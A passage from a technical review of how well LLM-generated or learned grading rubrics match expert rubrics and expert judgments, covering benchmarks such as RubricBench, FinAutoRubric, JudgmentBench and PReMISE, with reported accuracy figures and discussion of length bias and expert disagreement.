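In both cases, the model wrote criteria for fulfilling the request as stated. This probably also explains the results on safety, where the better answer is often a refusal, because a rubric that rewards doing what the user asked will quite reliably favour the unsafe answer. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, judges using their own rubrics chose correctly on only about 25% to 39% of the safety pairs, well below chance, while most of them exceeded 90% with human rubrics.

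Choices between answers might correct this, because an annotator who prefers the honest refusal provides evidence that no prompt contains.

### Learned criteria with the accuracy of human ones

Support Vector Rubrics, which learns a bank of criteria and their weights from preference pairs, has the best published result of this kind. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, Sun and colleagues report 82.8% accuracy on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% for the human rubrics and 59.0% for rubrics the judge wrote itself. The method did not use any of the human rubrics to build the bank. Four other judges using the same bank scored between 77.4% and 82.4%.

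The training data complicate the comparison because the bank comes from HelpSteer3, which is also one of the three sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed the 4.86% of the 38,459 training examples that shared a run of 13 words or symbols with a test benchmark. This prevents the method from memorising test pairs, but the remaining examples still come from the same annotation project, with the same instructions to annotators and similar prompts and answers. On the pairs from HelpSteer3, the method is therefore partly predicting the habits of annotators it has already learned from, an advantage that the people who wrote the human rubrics did not have.

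Some evidence suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues compare how many pairs the learned bank and the human rubrics got right in each category. Three categories, "general", "code" and "stem", have the same names as parts of HelpSteer3. The learned bank got seven fewer pairs right than the human rubrics across those three categories and four more across the rest. If the three categories do come from HelpSteer3, a method that depended on familiar data should show the opposite pattern.

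Similar accuracy also doesn't mean that the bank contains similar criteria. The two sources lead to these verdicts on the 1,147 pairs:

| | Human rubric correct | Human rubric wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned bank correct | 798 | 152 |
| Learned bank wrong | 155 | 42 |

The two rubrics disagree on 307 of the 1,147 pairs (26.8%). Both are wrong on 42 pairs, compared with about 33 if their errors were unrelated (197 × 194 / 1,147). If they measured the same things, they would both be wrong much more often.

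The method also selects different criteria than an expert would. Coding and science account for nearly half of RubricBench, but the bank's 186 criteria for them make up only 34 of the 45,693 selections that Sun and colleagues count on the benchmark. Safety criteria, many of them about whether a refusal is clear, make up about a third of the selections, although only 7% of the pairs concern safety. The method still picks the preferred answer on 83.4% of coding pairs, but almost certainly not by checking what a programmer would check.

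A single criterion per prompt, chosen without seeing the answers, is enough to reach 81.5%. Sun and colleagues infer that close pairs often depend on one decisive requirement. The result may also reflect how the benchmark was selected. Many of the worse answers are longer or more polished than they should be, so a criterion such as "avoids unrequested expansion" could decide many pairs on different subjects.

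Results on other benchmarks suggest that the gain depends on the kind of pair. The same judge averaged 87.2% with the learned criteria and 87.0% without any rubric across the parts of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, which are less selective.

The bank has gaps similar to those in the SQL and savings examples. It has no criterion for asking when information is missing, so when a user pasted 29 numbers without labels, it ranked a confident but doubtful calculation above a question about what the numbers meant. It also has no criterion for whether the answer does the task. When a user wanted a self-introduction polished, it ranked a list of suggestions above a revised text because the list was clearly structured. In coding, 118 of its 159 criteria concern format, so neat code that doesn't work can score higher than untidy working code.

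The learned criteria remain weakest on safety relative to the human rubrics, with 83.8% against 92.5%. The gap is only seven pairs out of about 80, but the other benchmarks also show a weakness on safety. Adding the learned criteria lowered the judge's safety accuracy from 91.4% with no rubric to 82.8% on RewardBench, and from 83.3% to 72.4% on RewardBench 2. Sun and colleagues point to the training data, which contain few choices involving refusals. A method can't be expected to infer a requirement that rarely affects the choices it learns from, and only 33 of the bank's 1,024 criteria are about safety.

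### Same topics, different scores

Conversely, a rubric can cover nearly everything the experts listed and still score answers differently. This is clear in finance, where many expert criteria require a specific figure. An expert might write "gives net debt as 4.1 times earnings", and a model might write "calculates the ratio of net debt to earnings". Both criteria cover the same ratio, but an answer that gives 2.7 fails the first and may well pass the second, unless the judge knows the right figure.

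In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) measured coverage in two ways. Coverage by topic requires only that a generated criterion check for the same thing as the expert's, and the stricter version also requires the same expected value. They then scored eight models' answers to each question with both rubrics and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau.

The table compares the paper's method with Qworld, which expands a question into scenarios and perspectives and generates criteria for each. The rows are three financial benchmarks with expert rubrics.

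| Benchmark and method | Coverage by topic, % | Coverage including the value, % | Tau with expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench, Qworld | 91.8 | 24.1 | 0.42 |
| BigFinanceBench, FinAutoRubric | 77.7 | 60.8 | 0.62 |
| FrontierFinance, Qworld | 68.1 | 17.1 | 0.35 |
| FrontierFinance, FinAutoRubric | 44.6 | 40.7 | 0.51 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark, Qworld | 93.9 | 16.9 | 0.54 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark, FinAutoRubric | 93.5 | 80.8 | 0.68 |

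Qworld covers more topics on all three benchmarks, but of the six methods tested, it agrees least with the expert rankings. On BigFinanceBench, it covers the topics of more than nine in ten expert criteria but includes the expected value for only a quarter of those criteria.

In FinAutoRubric, experts write general guidance on evidence, calculations and points. For each question, one model then looks up or computes every expected value, using only sources available by a fixed date, and a model from a different developer checks the sources and repeats the calculations. When Lee and colleagues left out these reviews on BigFinanceBench, coverage including the value fell from 60.8% to 41.9%, and tau fell from 0.62 to 0.52.

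Including the right values doesn't guarantee agreement either. On FrontierFinance, EvalAgent, a method that collects criteria from web pages, included the expected value for only 21.5% of expert criteria but had a tau of 0.54, about the same as FinAutoRubric's. Lee and colleagues say this is because the expert rubrics list many facts that the questions don't ask for.

Reusable rubrics are especially prone to this problem. A criterion such as "states the correct deadline" can't specify the deadline if it has to apply to hundreds of questions. It may match an expert's criterion in meaning and still leave the judge to work out the correct deadline, which is the hardest part of the judgment.

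### Learning from expert rubrics directly

Developers who have expert rubrics for some prompts can use them to generate rubrics for new ones. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared several ways to generate rubrics, using the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench and the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B. The simplest method gives the model only the new prompt. A second adds 20 randomly chosen prompts and their physician rubrics as examples. Retrieval instead adds the 20 prompts most similar to the new one, with their rubrics. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce physician rubrics, and reinforcement learning rewards it mainly for writing criteria similar to the physicians'.

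For 300 new prompts, a small judge model rated how close each generated criterion was to the nearest physician criterion, and how close each physician criterion was to the nearest generated one. The table shows these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, with the two directions combined as in F1. The next column shows the amount of shared wording. For the last two columns, a judge scored one human-written answer per prompt with both rubrics.

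| Method | Similarity in meaning | Similarity in wording | Rank correlation of scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| Random examples | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Retrieval | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Retrieval, no reasoning step | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
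| Physicians' rubrics | – | – | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Retrieval did best and required no training. When the model reasoned before writing, retrieved examples were only slightly better than random ones (0.50 against 0.47), and much of the remaining gain came from switching the reasoning off. Fine-tuning made the rubrics sound more like a physician's, but they were less similar in meaning to the physicians' rubrics than those written without examples. Reinforcement learning increased similarity in meaning, which was part of its reward, but the resulting scores agreed less with the physicians' scores than the untrained model's scores did.

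With one answer per prompt, the correlations show only whether two rubrics agree on which prompts received good answers. A rubric also has to rank different answers to the same prompt, and the correlations can't show whether two rubrics would rank them in the same order.

The simplest method gave an average score of −0.04, although the same answers averaged 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics. One of Dhole's examples suggests a reason. A woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The rubric written from the prompt alone has ten criteria, and half of them have the wrong sign. One assigns −4 points to "Does not downplay the urgency of complications", so a judge applying it literally would deduct points for good advice. The five sensible criteria total 17 points and the five reversed ones total −17, so an answer that met all ten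 would score zero.

The rubric written with retrieval contains one such error among its twelve criteria. It is also more specific and includes, for example, preparing transport to a better-equipped facility. But it counts the same point twice by rewarding a response that urges a transfer and separately penalising one that doesn't. Overall, retrieval reduced the share of physician criteria that the generated rubrics missed from 56% to 41%, but increased the share of overlapping pairs of criteria from 13% to 17%.

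Comparing criteria by wording or meaning doesn't detect when the sign of a criterion's points is reversed, because it ignores the points. The induced criterion "Does not downplay the urgency" would count as a good match for a physician's criterion on urgency whether it was worth 4 points or −4.

### What a missing match means

Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched rate the "hallucination rate", but a valid criterion can be missing from the human rubric. In the Lisbon example, opening hours would help the grandparents even though the expert didn't list them. RubricBench's annotators wrote down only core requirements and kept only those that two people agreed on, so their rubrics are bound to leave out many reasonable criteria.

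Zhang and colleagues' data suggest that the unmatched rate overstates the problem. They had a model rate how necessary each criterion was for its prompt. The model rated 17.9% of the generated criteria as invented or irrelevant, far below the unmatched rates of 54% to 76%. It gave the same rating to 10.1% of the human criteria.

*DoGBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents write software documentation, provides more direct evidence. The software's maintainers and a set of agents wrote rubrics for the same tasks without seeing each other's work. The generated rubrics covered 90.9% of the maintainers' 242 criteria, but only 59.8% of the 361 generated criteria had a counterpart. Of the 137 that were absent from the maintainers' rubrics, 76 were routine checks that reviewers often leave unwritten. When the experts later read the generated rubrics, they often agreed with criteria they hadn't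 thought of, so a developer who deleted every unmatched criterion would lose some that experts support.

Low coverage is stronger evidence of a fault, because an expert considered each missing criterion important enough to write down. But that evidence depends on the expert rubric being sound, and experts make mistakes and leave criteria out.

The figures also depend on what counts as a match. RubricBench uses a strict definition, which requires a criterion to be equivalent to the expert's. If an expert asks for "rest stops and toilets along the route" and the induced rubric has separate criteria for rest stops and toilets, both count as unmatched and coverage falls, although together they check the same thing. A looser rule can produce very different results. In Dhole's tests, 55.7% of the criteria written from the prompt alone were unmatched when the minimum similarity was 0.2, and 8.7%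 when it was 0.1.

Matching is also prone to error. RubricBench's matching model agreed with human annotators on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria. If both labelled about 70% of the criteria as unmatched, they would agree on 58% by chance, and kappa would be only 0.5. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) counts two criteria as a match if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.7, instead of using a language model. This gives the same result every time, but criteria that demand opposite things, such as recommending a drug and warning against it, can have similar embeddings.

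RubricBench's human rubrics cover only its own difficult pairs, so its results don't show how large the accuracy gap is on ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that mislead judges, in some cases because judge models had reasoned badly about them. This selection makes the models look worse than they would on ordinary pairs and gives human rubrics more errors to correct. On the three less selective benchmarks that Sun and colleagues used, a judge without a rubric was already right 87.0% of the time, so a rubric could add at most 13 points. Rubrics that the judge wrote itself reduced its accuracy there to 78.5%.

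## How far experts' stated criteria reflect what they value

RubricBench and the financial benchmarks use an expert's rubric as the answer key, so every difference from it counts against the induced rubric. This comparison is fair only if the experts wrote down what they value. They may have left out things they would notice in a real answer, or given points for things that hardly affect their judgment.

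### Lawyers with and without a rubric

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers assess answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist or finding weaknesses in a motion. Other legal experts had written and reviewed a rubric for each task. A lawyer saw three answers to a task and either scored each with the rubric or compared them in pairs, choosing the better one each time. Lawyers alternated between the methods and never used both on the same task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

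To compare the methods, Yang and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. They then checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

| | Choices between answers | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, judgments pooled by task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
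| Single comparisons that favoured the higher level (ties count as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlations make the gap look larger than it is for any one lawyer, because pooling their judgments amplifies a small difference in accuracy. Individual judgments are right 66.9% of the time in one case and 54.2% in the other, a difference of about 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 19). On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels. If their judgments are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time at the higher accuracy and about 64% at the lower. With only three levels to rank, a single swap of neighbours also lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5.

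The rubrics separated excellent answers from intermediate ones poorly because most criteria gave both the same result. When two such answers were compared on a single positive criterion, they received equal points about three quarters of the time. The excellent answer earned more points in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. In five rubrics that Yang and colleagues examined closely, most criteria checked completeness, so a memo could meet them by mentioning every required point, even if it analysed those points badly.

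GPT-5.4 had more trouble with the same rubrics, and its scores favoured the higher level only 42.7% of the time. It gave excellent answers more points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4 on average) but also deducted more (3.0 against 1.9), so the excellent answers scored slightly lower overall. When Yang and colleagues ignored the deductions, the share of tasks on which excellent answers outscored intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83% with the model's scores, but only from 57% to 63% with the lawyers' scores. The model may have applied the penalties badly, as Li and colleagues suspected of their judges, or the excellent answers may have contained more to penalise.

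### Whether the intended order was right

The study's main weakness is that the intended order came from the instructions to Claude, and nobody independently established that the "excellent" answers were better. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience reviewed the approach and found the differences realistic. But the most experienced participants agreed least with the order. Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, while those with three years or less did so in 74.6%. The junior group was very small, so the size of the gap is unreliable, but the order may partly reflect qualities that senior lawyers don't value.

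Length could be one of those. The higher-quality answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. The lawyers didn't always pick the longer answer, or they would have scored 99.3% instead of 66.9%. But length did affect their choices. When Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again, with the lower-quality answer replaced by a new version that was longer than the excellent one, the excellent answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

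They estimate the effect of length with a simple model:

- before the reversal: win rate = 50% + Q + L
- after the reversal: win rate = 50% + Q − L

L is the advantage associated with being longer, and Q is the remaining advantage. Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about two thirds of the original advantage is associated with length. This estimate depends on the reversal having changed nothing else, which is doubtful because a longer answer may contain more useful analysis.

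With length balanced, the excellent answer would win 57.0% of the time, close to the 54.2% for rubric scores. However, the two figures cover different sets of pairs, and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. The choices may therefore have little or no advantage over the rubrics once length is balanced.

Individual choices are also unreliable. When two lawyers compared the same two quality levels on the same task, usually in different versions, they favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time. The study gives good reason to doubt that these expert rubrics captured everything that makes legal work good. It is much weaker evidence that a lawyer's quick preference is a better standard. A different set of rubrics might also have done better.

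### Criteria that change during grading

The criteria an expert writes also depend on which outputs the expert has already seen. The nine developers in *Who Validates the Validators?* were building checks for a program that picks out well-known people and things from tweets. As they graded outputs, they added new criteria and changed what their existing ones meant. Two of them at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of the two also gave a bad grade twice to an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

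Participants could also mean different things by the same criterion. All of them wanted a criterion against hashtags, but one thought a tweet containing "#Nike" should not produce an entry for Nike at all, while another wanted the entry without the hash sign. An automatic check that looked for the sign matched the second participant's grades but not the first's.

An expert's early and late grades may therefore follow different standards, and a rubric fitted to all of them will mix the two. A developer can check for this by asking the expert to regrade some of the first answers at the end. *Who Validates the Validators?* argues that criteria may never settle, because people keep adapting them to the outputs they see. This claim goes beyond the paper's evidence, since participants used the tool for at most 40 minutes.

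Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, looked for the same effect among experts in a subject. Five dietitians and five mathematics teachers wrote criteria for three prompts in their field. They then read three models' answers to each prompt and revised their criteria or added more. The dietitians' criteria changed in emphasis:

| Subject of the criteria | Average number before seeing answers | Average number added or revised afterwards |
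|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Personalisation | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Understandable wording | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |

The last column counts only additions and revisions, so a low number there doesn't mean that the dietitians abandoned their earlier criteria. But the new criteria were much more often about presentation.

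Some of the changes were clearly improvements. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after seeing them recommended in an answer. She already knew that these diets could be harmful, but she hadn't written it down when she had only the prompt to work from. The same dietitian also added a requirement for a bulleted list of foods, which looks more like a reaction to the layout of the answers. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes refine the experts' standards or overfit them to the outputs.

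Their study can't settle this, because they asked for revisions and didn't test whether the later criteria led to better judgments. Researchers could find out by showing different experts different sets of answers. Criteria that experts give regardless of which set they see are more likely to reflect the profession's standards.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people who assessed chatbot answers over two rounds. With practice, they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but tended to judge them by number rather than by whether they were genuine or relevant.

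### Reasons people give for their judgments

Experts might also be wrong about why they prefer an answer. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which psychologists changed people's behaviour or opinions and then asked them about the change. They concluded that people often can't observe the mental processes behind their judgments, so when asked for a reason, they name a cause that seems plausible. That reason is correct only when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible.

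In one of these experiments, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays arguing against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write them moved towards the view they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported the same opinion they held now, although their earlier answers showed otherwise. People in a control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately. An expert whose criteria drift during grading may likewise sincerely believe that the criteria never changed.

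If Nisbett and Wilson are right, experts' stated criteria should be most reliable when the judgment rested on an obvious, respectable reason, such as a wrong dose or a missed deadline. They should be least reliable when it was influenced by something like length or formatting, which few experts would consider a good reason. A lawyer who prefers the longer of two memos will probably say that it is more thorough, and may be right. A language model that explains the choice also gives a plausible reason, so its explanation could match the expert's even if that reason had nothing to do with the choice.

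*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) disputes this conclusion, calling the review selective and incomplete and arguing that cues about what the experimenters expected could explain the data. Much of the evidence also concerns ordinary people whose attitudes an experimenter had manipulated. By contrast, an accountant who explains why a valuation is wrong has training in giving reasons, and colleagues can check those reasons. The findings still make it unsafe to assume that an expert's reasons are complete, though they don't show that such explanations are usually false.

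### Stated and inferred weights

Researchers who study human judgment can compare what experts say is important with what influences their ratings. They show an expert many cases described by the same few factors and record an overall rating for each case. They then fit an equation that predicts the ratings from the factors, and the size of each coefficient indicates how much that factor influenced the expert. The expert separately states how important each factor is, for example by dividing 100 points among the factors.

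Suppose an editor says she weights accuracy at 50, originality at 30 and style at 20. Across 200 manuscripts, with all three qualities scored on the same scale, one extra point for accuracy raises her overall rating by 0.80, one for originality by 0.15 and one for style by 0.05. Her inferred weights are therefore 80, 15 and 5, so her ratings depend much more on accuracy than she believes.

Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed this kind of research in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing*. They reported that judges tended to overstate the importance of minor factors and understate how much they relied on a few major ones. The editor illustrates this pattern. Rubric writers may do the same, which would explain why a long list of minor criteria can outweigh the one that decides the expert's judgment.

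Inferred weights can also be misleading. If nearly all the manuscripts are accurate, accuracy can't explain the differences between ratings and will seem unimportant, even though the editor would reject an inaccurate manuscript at once. If accurate manuscripts are usually also well written, the equation can't separate the effects of the two qualities on her ratings. And an equation can predict judgments well even if it doesn't match how the expert reasons.

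Fixed weights may also be the wrong way to represent an expert's knowledge. Slovic points out in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, his study of a stockbroker, that experts must be able to reinterpret one fact in light of others. For example, high debt may be alarming in a shrinking company but sensible in a growing one. A rubric that always deducts two points for high debt can't express this, whether the weight comes from the stockbroker or from an equation.

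Michalski and Chilausky (1980) built two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, one from what experts told them and one by induction from diagnosed examples. The induced rules did better on new cases, which supports the idea that experts' decisions can contain more usable knowledge than their explanations. But which disease a plant has is a matter of fact, so the study could use correct labels for both induction and testing. Opinions about essays or legal memos can't be checked this way, and rules induced from them include the experts' biases along with their knowledge.

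### Disagreement between experts

A rubric that perfectly described one expert's values might not describe another's. In *PRBench*, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts apply the same finished criteria to answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, marking each criterion as met or unmet. The experts' kappa was 0.589, which would mean they agreed on about 79% of verdicts if each marked half of the criteria as met. Because the criteria were already written, this agreement doesn't show whether the experts would write similar rubrics.

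That is a lot of disagreement, given that the instructions were to write criteria that each check one thing, contain all the information needed, and would get the same verdict from most readers. A second expert had also reviewed and edited the work. A single expert's verdicts are therefore a noisy standard even when the rubric is fixed.

Akyürek and colleagues also asked independent experts whether the criteria were clear and valid, and found 93.9% agreement. This suggests that most of the listed criteria are sound, but it doesn't show that a second expert would have written the same list. In Shah and colleagues' study, clinicians who each wrote a rubric for the same case ranked the notes for that case quite differently.

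Turner and Upshur (2002) found that rating scales derived from samples of students' work depended on both who made the scale and which samples they used. An induced rubric, which a language model helps make, can vary for the same two reasons. A developer who runs the induction once, on one set of answers, can't tell which criteria would remain if the makers or the answers changed.

A match with one expert's rubric is therefore hard to interpret without a second expert's. Suppose an induced rubric covers 55% of the first expert's criteria. If a second expert's independent rubric covers 60%, the induced rubric is nearly as close to the first expert's as a colleague's is. If the second expert's covers 90%, the induced rubric has missed many criteria that experts agree on. Most comparisons of induced and expert rubrics don't report the overlap between experts.

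### Criteria as norms

A good reply to much of this evidence is that a criterion can express how experts think they should judge, even if it doesn't describe how they make quick judgments.

A doctor comparing two replies about a painkiller might prefer the friendlier one and overlook that it never mentions a dangerous interaction with another drug, even though her written rubric requires that warning. The rubric would predict her choice badly, but if someone pointed out the omission, she would almost certainly change the choice and keep the rule. Professions write safety rules down because people forget them when they are busy or impressed by something else.

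A criterion can also describe people's choices correctly and still not belong in a rubric. Findeis and colleagues found a preference for overly lengthy answers in human choices, but few of the people who made those choices would want a model trained to write such answers.

When a stated criterion and a choice conflict, a developer can show the expert both and ask which one to change. If the doctor changes her choice, the criterion is a norm she endorses, and the original choice was a mistake. If she keeps her choice and says the warning was unnecessary for this patient, the criterion is too broad and needs an exception. Bem and McConnell's result is a reason to record the original choice and criterion beforehand, since people may not remember what they used to think. Experts may also defend a rule only because they have already written it down, like the participant who gave bad grades for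 the sake of consistency. Asking a second expert who hasn't seen the rule would help.

This defence works better for criteria than for weights. The doctor can be certain that a reply must mention a dangerous interaction without knowing whether the warning should be worth four points or eight. The defence also fails if a rubric leaves out something the experts value. If the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* valued sound analysis but their rubrics mostly checked completeness, a poor memo could score highly even if every lawyer endorsed every norm in the rubrics.

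## Testing a rubric by whether it predicts expert judgments

Experts' written criteria don't fully capture what they value, so a developer can test an induced rubric against their judgments instead. A rubric that captures a doctor's standards should help a judge predict which of two new answers the doctor will prefer. This is the most common test of induced rubrics, but a rubric can pass it without capturing the doctor's standards.

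### The standard test

The developer sets aside some expert judgments when inducing the rubric, then has a judge model predict them once with the rubric and once without it. The difference in accuracy is the rubric's contribution. High accuracy with the rubric means little alone, because the judge may already share most of the experts' preferences.

Comparing a rubric with another judging prompt depends entirely on the cases where their verdicts differ, and there may be very few of them. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) induced a rubric for deciding whether an AI agent had completed a customer-service task, in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. On new tasks, the induced rubric and a generic judging prompt gave different verdicts on only three attempts, and each time the rubric correctly failed an attempt that the generic prompt had passed.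 The share of failed attempts that the judge accepted was 17.3% with the generic prompt and 11.5% with the rubric. But three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so this difference could easily be chance.

Even a useful rubric needs a large test set to show that it helps. Suppose a rubric changes 10% of verdicts, and 60% of those changes are improvements. Over 1,000 pairs, it improves 60 verdicts and worsens 40, so accuracy rises by two percentage points, which only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

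The developer also has to decide how to split the data. Splitting the pairs at random is simple but often too lenient. Four answers to one prompt make six pairs, and a random split may put some in the induction set and others in the test set. A criterion such as "recommends about 150 mEq" could then do well on the test pairs while being useless for any other patient. Keeping all pairs from a prompt in the same set prevents this. Comments should be split by document for the same reason, because two comments on one thesis proposal often concern the same weakness.

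Holding out all of one expert's judgments shows whether the criteria apply to someone who didn't help shape them. If the same three doctors supply the judgments used to build the rubric and those used to test it, the rubric may include one doctor's preference for numbered lists and score higher on the test because of it. But if the aim is to reproduce a particular editor's taste, that editor's choices on new prompts are the right test. In either case, a developer who revises the rubric after seeing the test results needs a new test set.

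### When two criteria make the same predictions

Suppose a historian compares ten pairs of answers about medieval trade. In every pair, the longer answer is also the only one that cites a source. She prefers that answer in nine pairs. A model looking for criteria could propose "cites a source" or "is longer", and each would predict nine of her ten choices.

More pairs of the same kind wouldn't help. On 1,000 held-out pairs, the two criteria would make the same prediction every time, so their accuracy would be identical. Even if the longer answer lacked the citation in 5% of the pairs, the two accuracies could differ by at most five percentage points. To separate the criteria, the historian has to see pairs in which length and citations don't go together:

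| Answer A | Answer B | Choice if only sources matter | Choice if only length matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, cites a source | Long, no source | A | B |
| Short, cites a source | Long, cites a source | No preference | B |
| Short, no source | Long, no source | No preference | B |
| Long, cites a source | Long, no source | A | No preference |

The top row is the most useful because the two criteria predict opposite choices. The other rows help if the expert cares about both qualities to some extent. She might care about neither. Perhaps the longer answers were also more accurate, and she would have chosen them even without the citations.

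Psychologists met this problem long before language models. An equation that combines a patient's test results can often match a clinician's judgments. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) named such models after paramorphs, minerals with the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Similarly, an equation can give the same results as a clinician without following the same reasoning. Hoffman thought that the real process was complex and varied between clinicians, but that researchers could still study it rigorously.

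*Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed a widely used set of judgments that clinicians had made from patients' personality-test profiles. Models that accounted for the spread of each patient's scores fitted the judgments better than a simple weighted sum did. Rubrics that add up points for separate criteria have the same limitations as the weighted sum.

Such a model can still be useful. As *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* explains, an equation fitted to a person's judgments applies the same information consistently, which no human judge does. It can therefore sometimes be more accurate than the person it imitates. A rubric might improve on an expert's hurried choices in the same way. But "is longer" can substitute for "cites a source" only while longer answers also tend to cite sources, and it will fail on a language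 model that writes long answers without them.

### Six methods with similar accuracy

Roy and colleagues compared PReMISE, their method for finding criteria in preference pairs, with five other methods. Inverse Constitutional AI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ also learn from preferences, while AgentEval derives criteria from a description of the task. For each of four datasets, they induced rubrics from 1,000 pairs and tested them on up to 3,000 others. They used three judge models and prompted them in two ways, either to give an overall verdict straight away or to score each criterion first.

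They also examined properties that accuracy doesn't measure:

- **Structure** is the number of design checks, out of five, that an average criterion passes. Three models check whether it covers one thing, contradicts itself, can be assessed from the answer, is concrete enough to apply, and has a clear scope.
- **Agreement** is the alpha between three judge models' scores.
- **Unstable verdicts** are pairs on which at least one of five runs of the same judge differed from the majority.
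- **Applicability** is the share of a rubric's criteria that apply to a typical prompt.
- **Effective dimensionality** is roughly the number of different things that the criteria measure.

The PReMISE rubric appears twice in the table, before and after Roy and colleagues removed criteria that didn't consistently favour the preferred answer.

| Method | Criteria | Structure | Agreement | Unstable verdicts, % | Applicability, % | Effective dimensionality | Accuracy, % |
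|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 2.8 | 3.44 | 0.56 | 37.8 | 63 | 4 | 67.5 |
| Auto-Rubric | 20.0 | 3.94 | 0.32 | 13.9 | 3 | 10 | 68.7 |
| AutoRule | 26.2 | 2.12 | 0.51 | 25.9 | 40 | 18 | 68.2 |
| CritiQ | 5.8 | 4.40 | 0.36 | 34.6 | 75 | 7 | 68.1 |
| AgentEval | 4.0 | 3.38 | 0.58 | 28.1 | 82 | 3 | 68.2 |
| PReMISE, before selection | 20.0 | 4.21 | 0.53 | 26.3 | 58 | 15 | 65.0 |
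| PReMISE, after selection | 20.0 | 3.83 | 0.50 | 24.1 | 34 | 11 | 68.6 |

Most columns are averages over the four datasets, but applicability and effective dimensionality are for UltraFeedback only. Inverse Constitutional AI produced four criteria on UltraFeedback, so its dimensionality can exceed its average number of criteria.

No method leads on every measure, even when Roy and colleagues add a test of how easily answers can exploit the criteria. Auto-Rubric gives the most stable verdicts when one judge repeats the task, but different judges agree least about its criteria. AutoRule has the most criteria and the worst-formed ones. Yet all the rubrics are between 65% and 69% accurate, whether they have three criteria or twenty-six.

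This is partly because Auto-Rubric's criteria often don't apply. The average UltraFeedback prompt falls within the scope of only 0.6 of its 20 criteria, so at least 40% of the prompts must have had no applicable criterion. On those prompts, the judge had to decide without help from the rubric. The rubric still had the highest average accuracy in the table.

Effective dimensionality shows whether a long rubric is really measuring many things. If 20 criteria always give high scores to the same answers, they amount to one criterion, and the measure is close to 1. If their scores vary independently and by similar amounts, it is close to 20. To calculate it, Roy and colleagues first find the independent patterns in the scores and the share p of the total variation that each pattern explains:

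effective dimensionality = exp( −Σ p ln p )

If three patterns each explain a third of the variation, the result is 3. If one explains 80% and the others 10% each, it is about 1.9. A high value isn't necessarily good, because a judge that scored 20 criteria at random would produce nearly 20 independent patterns, none of them related to quality.

The judges did about as well without a rubric as with the best rubrics. Across five of the six combinations of judge and prompt, accuracy averaged 68.7% without a rubric, 68.7% with Auto-Rubric and 68.5% with PReMISE after selection. The other rubrics averaged lower. These averages leave out the sixth combination because DeepSeek-V3 often failed to give a usable reply in the required format when it had no rubric, which would make the comparison unfair. With the smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, the selected PReMISE rubric lowered accuracy from 66.4% to 65.8%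 for overall verdicts, and from 68.7% to 67.0% when the judge scored each criterion first.

The accuracies in the table therefore reflect the quality of the judges more than that of the rubrics. Strong judges already capture most general preferences, so a short reusable list may add little. Rubrics can still help, since human-written ones greatly improved accuracy on the deliberately difficult pairs in RubricBench.

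Agreement also varied widely between the datasets in this average. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V3 matched 82% of the labels in UltraFeedback but only 57% of those in a set of expert-level questions from Chatbot Arena. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, and another model may share its preferences.

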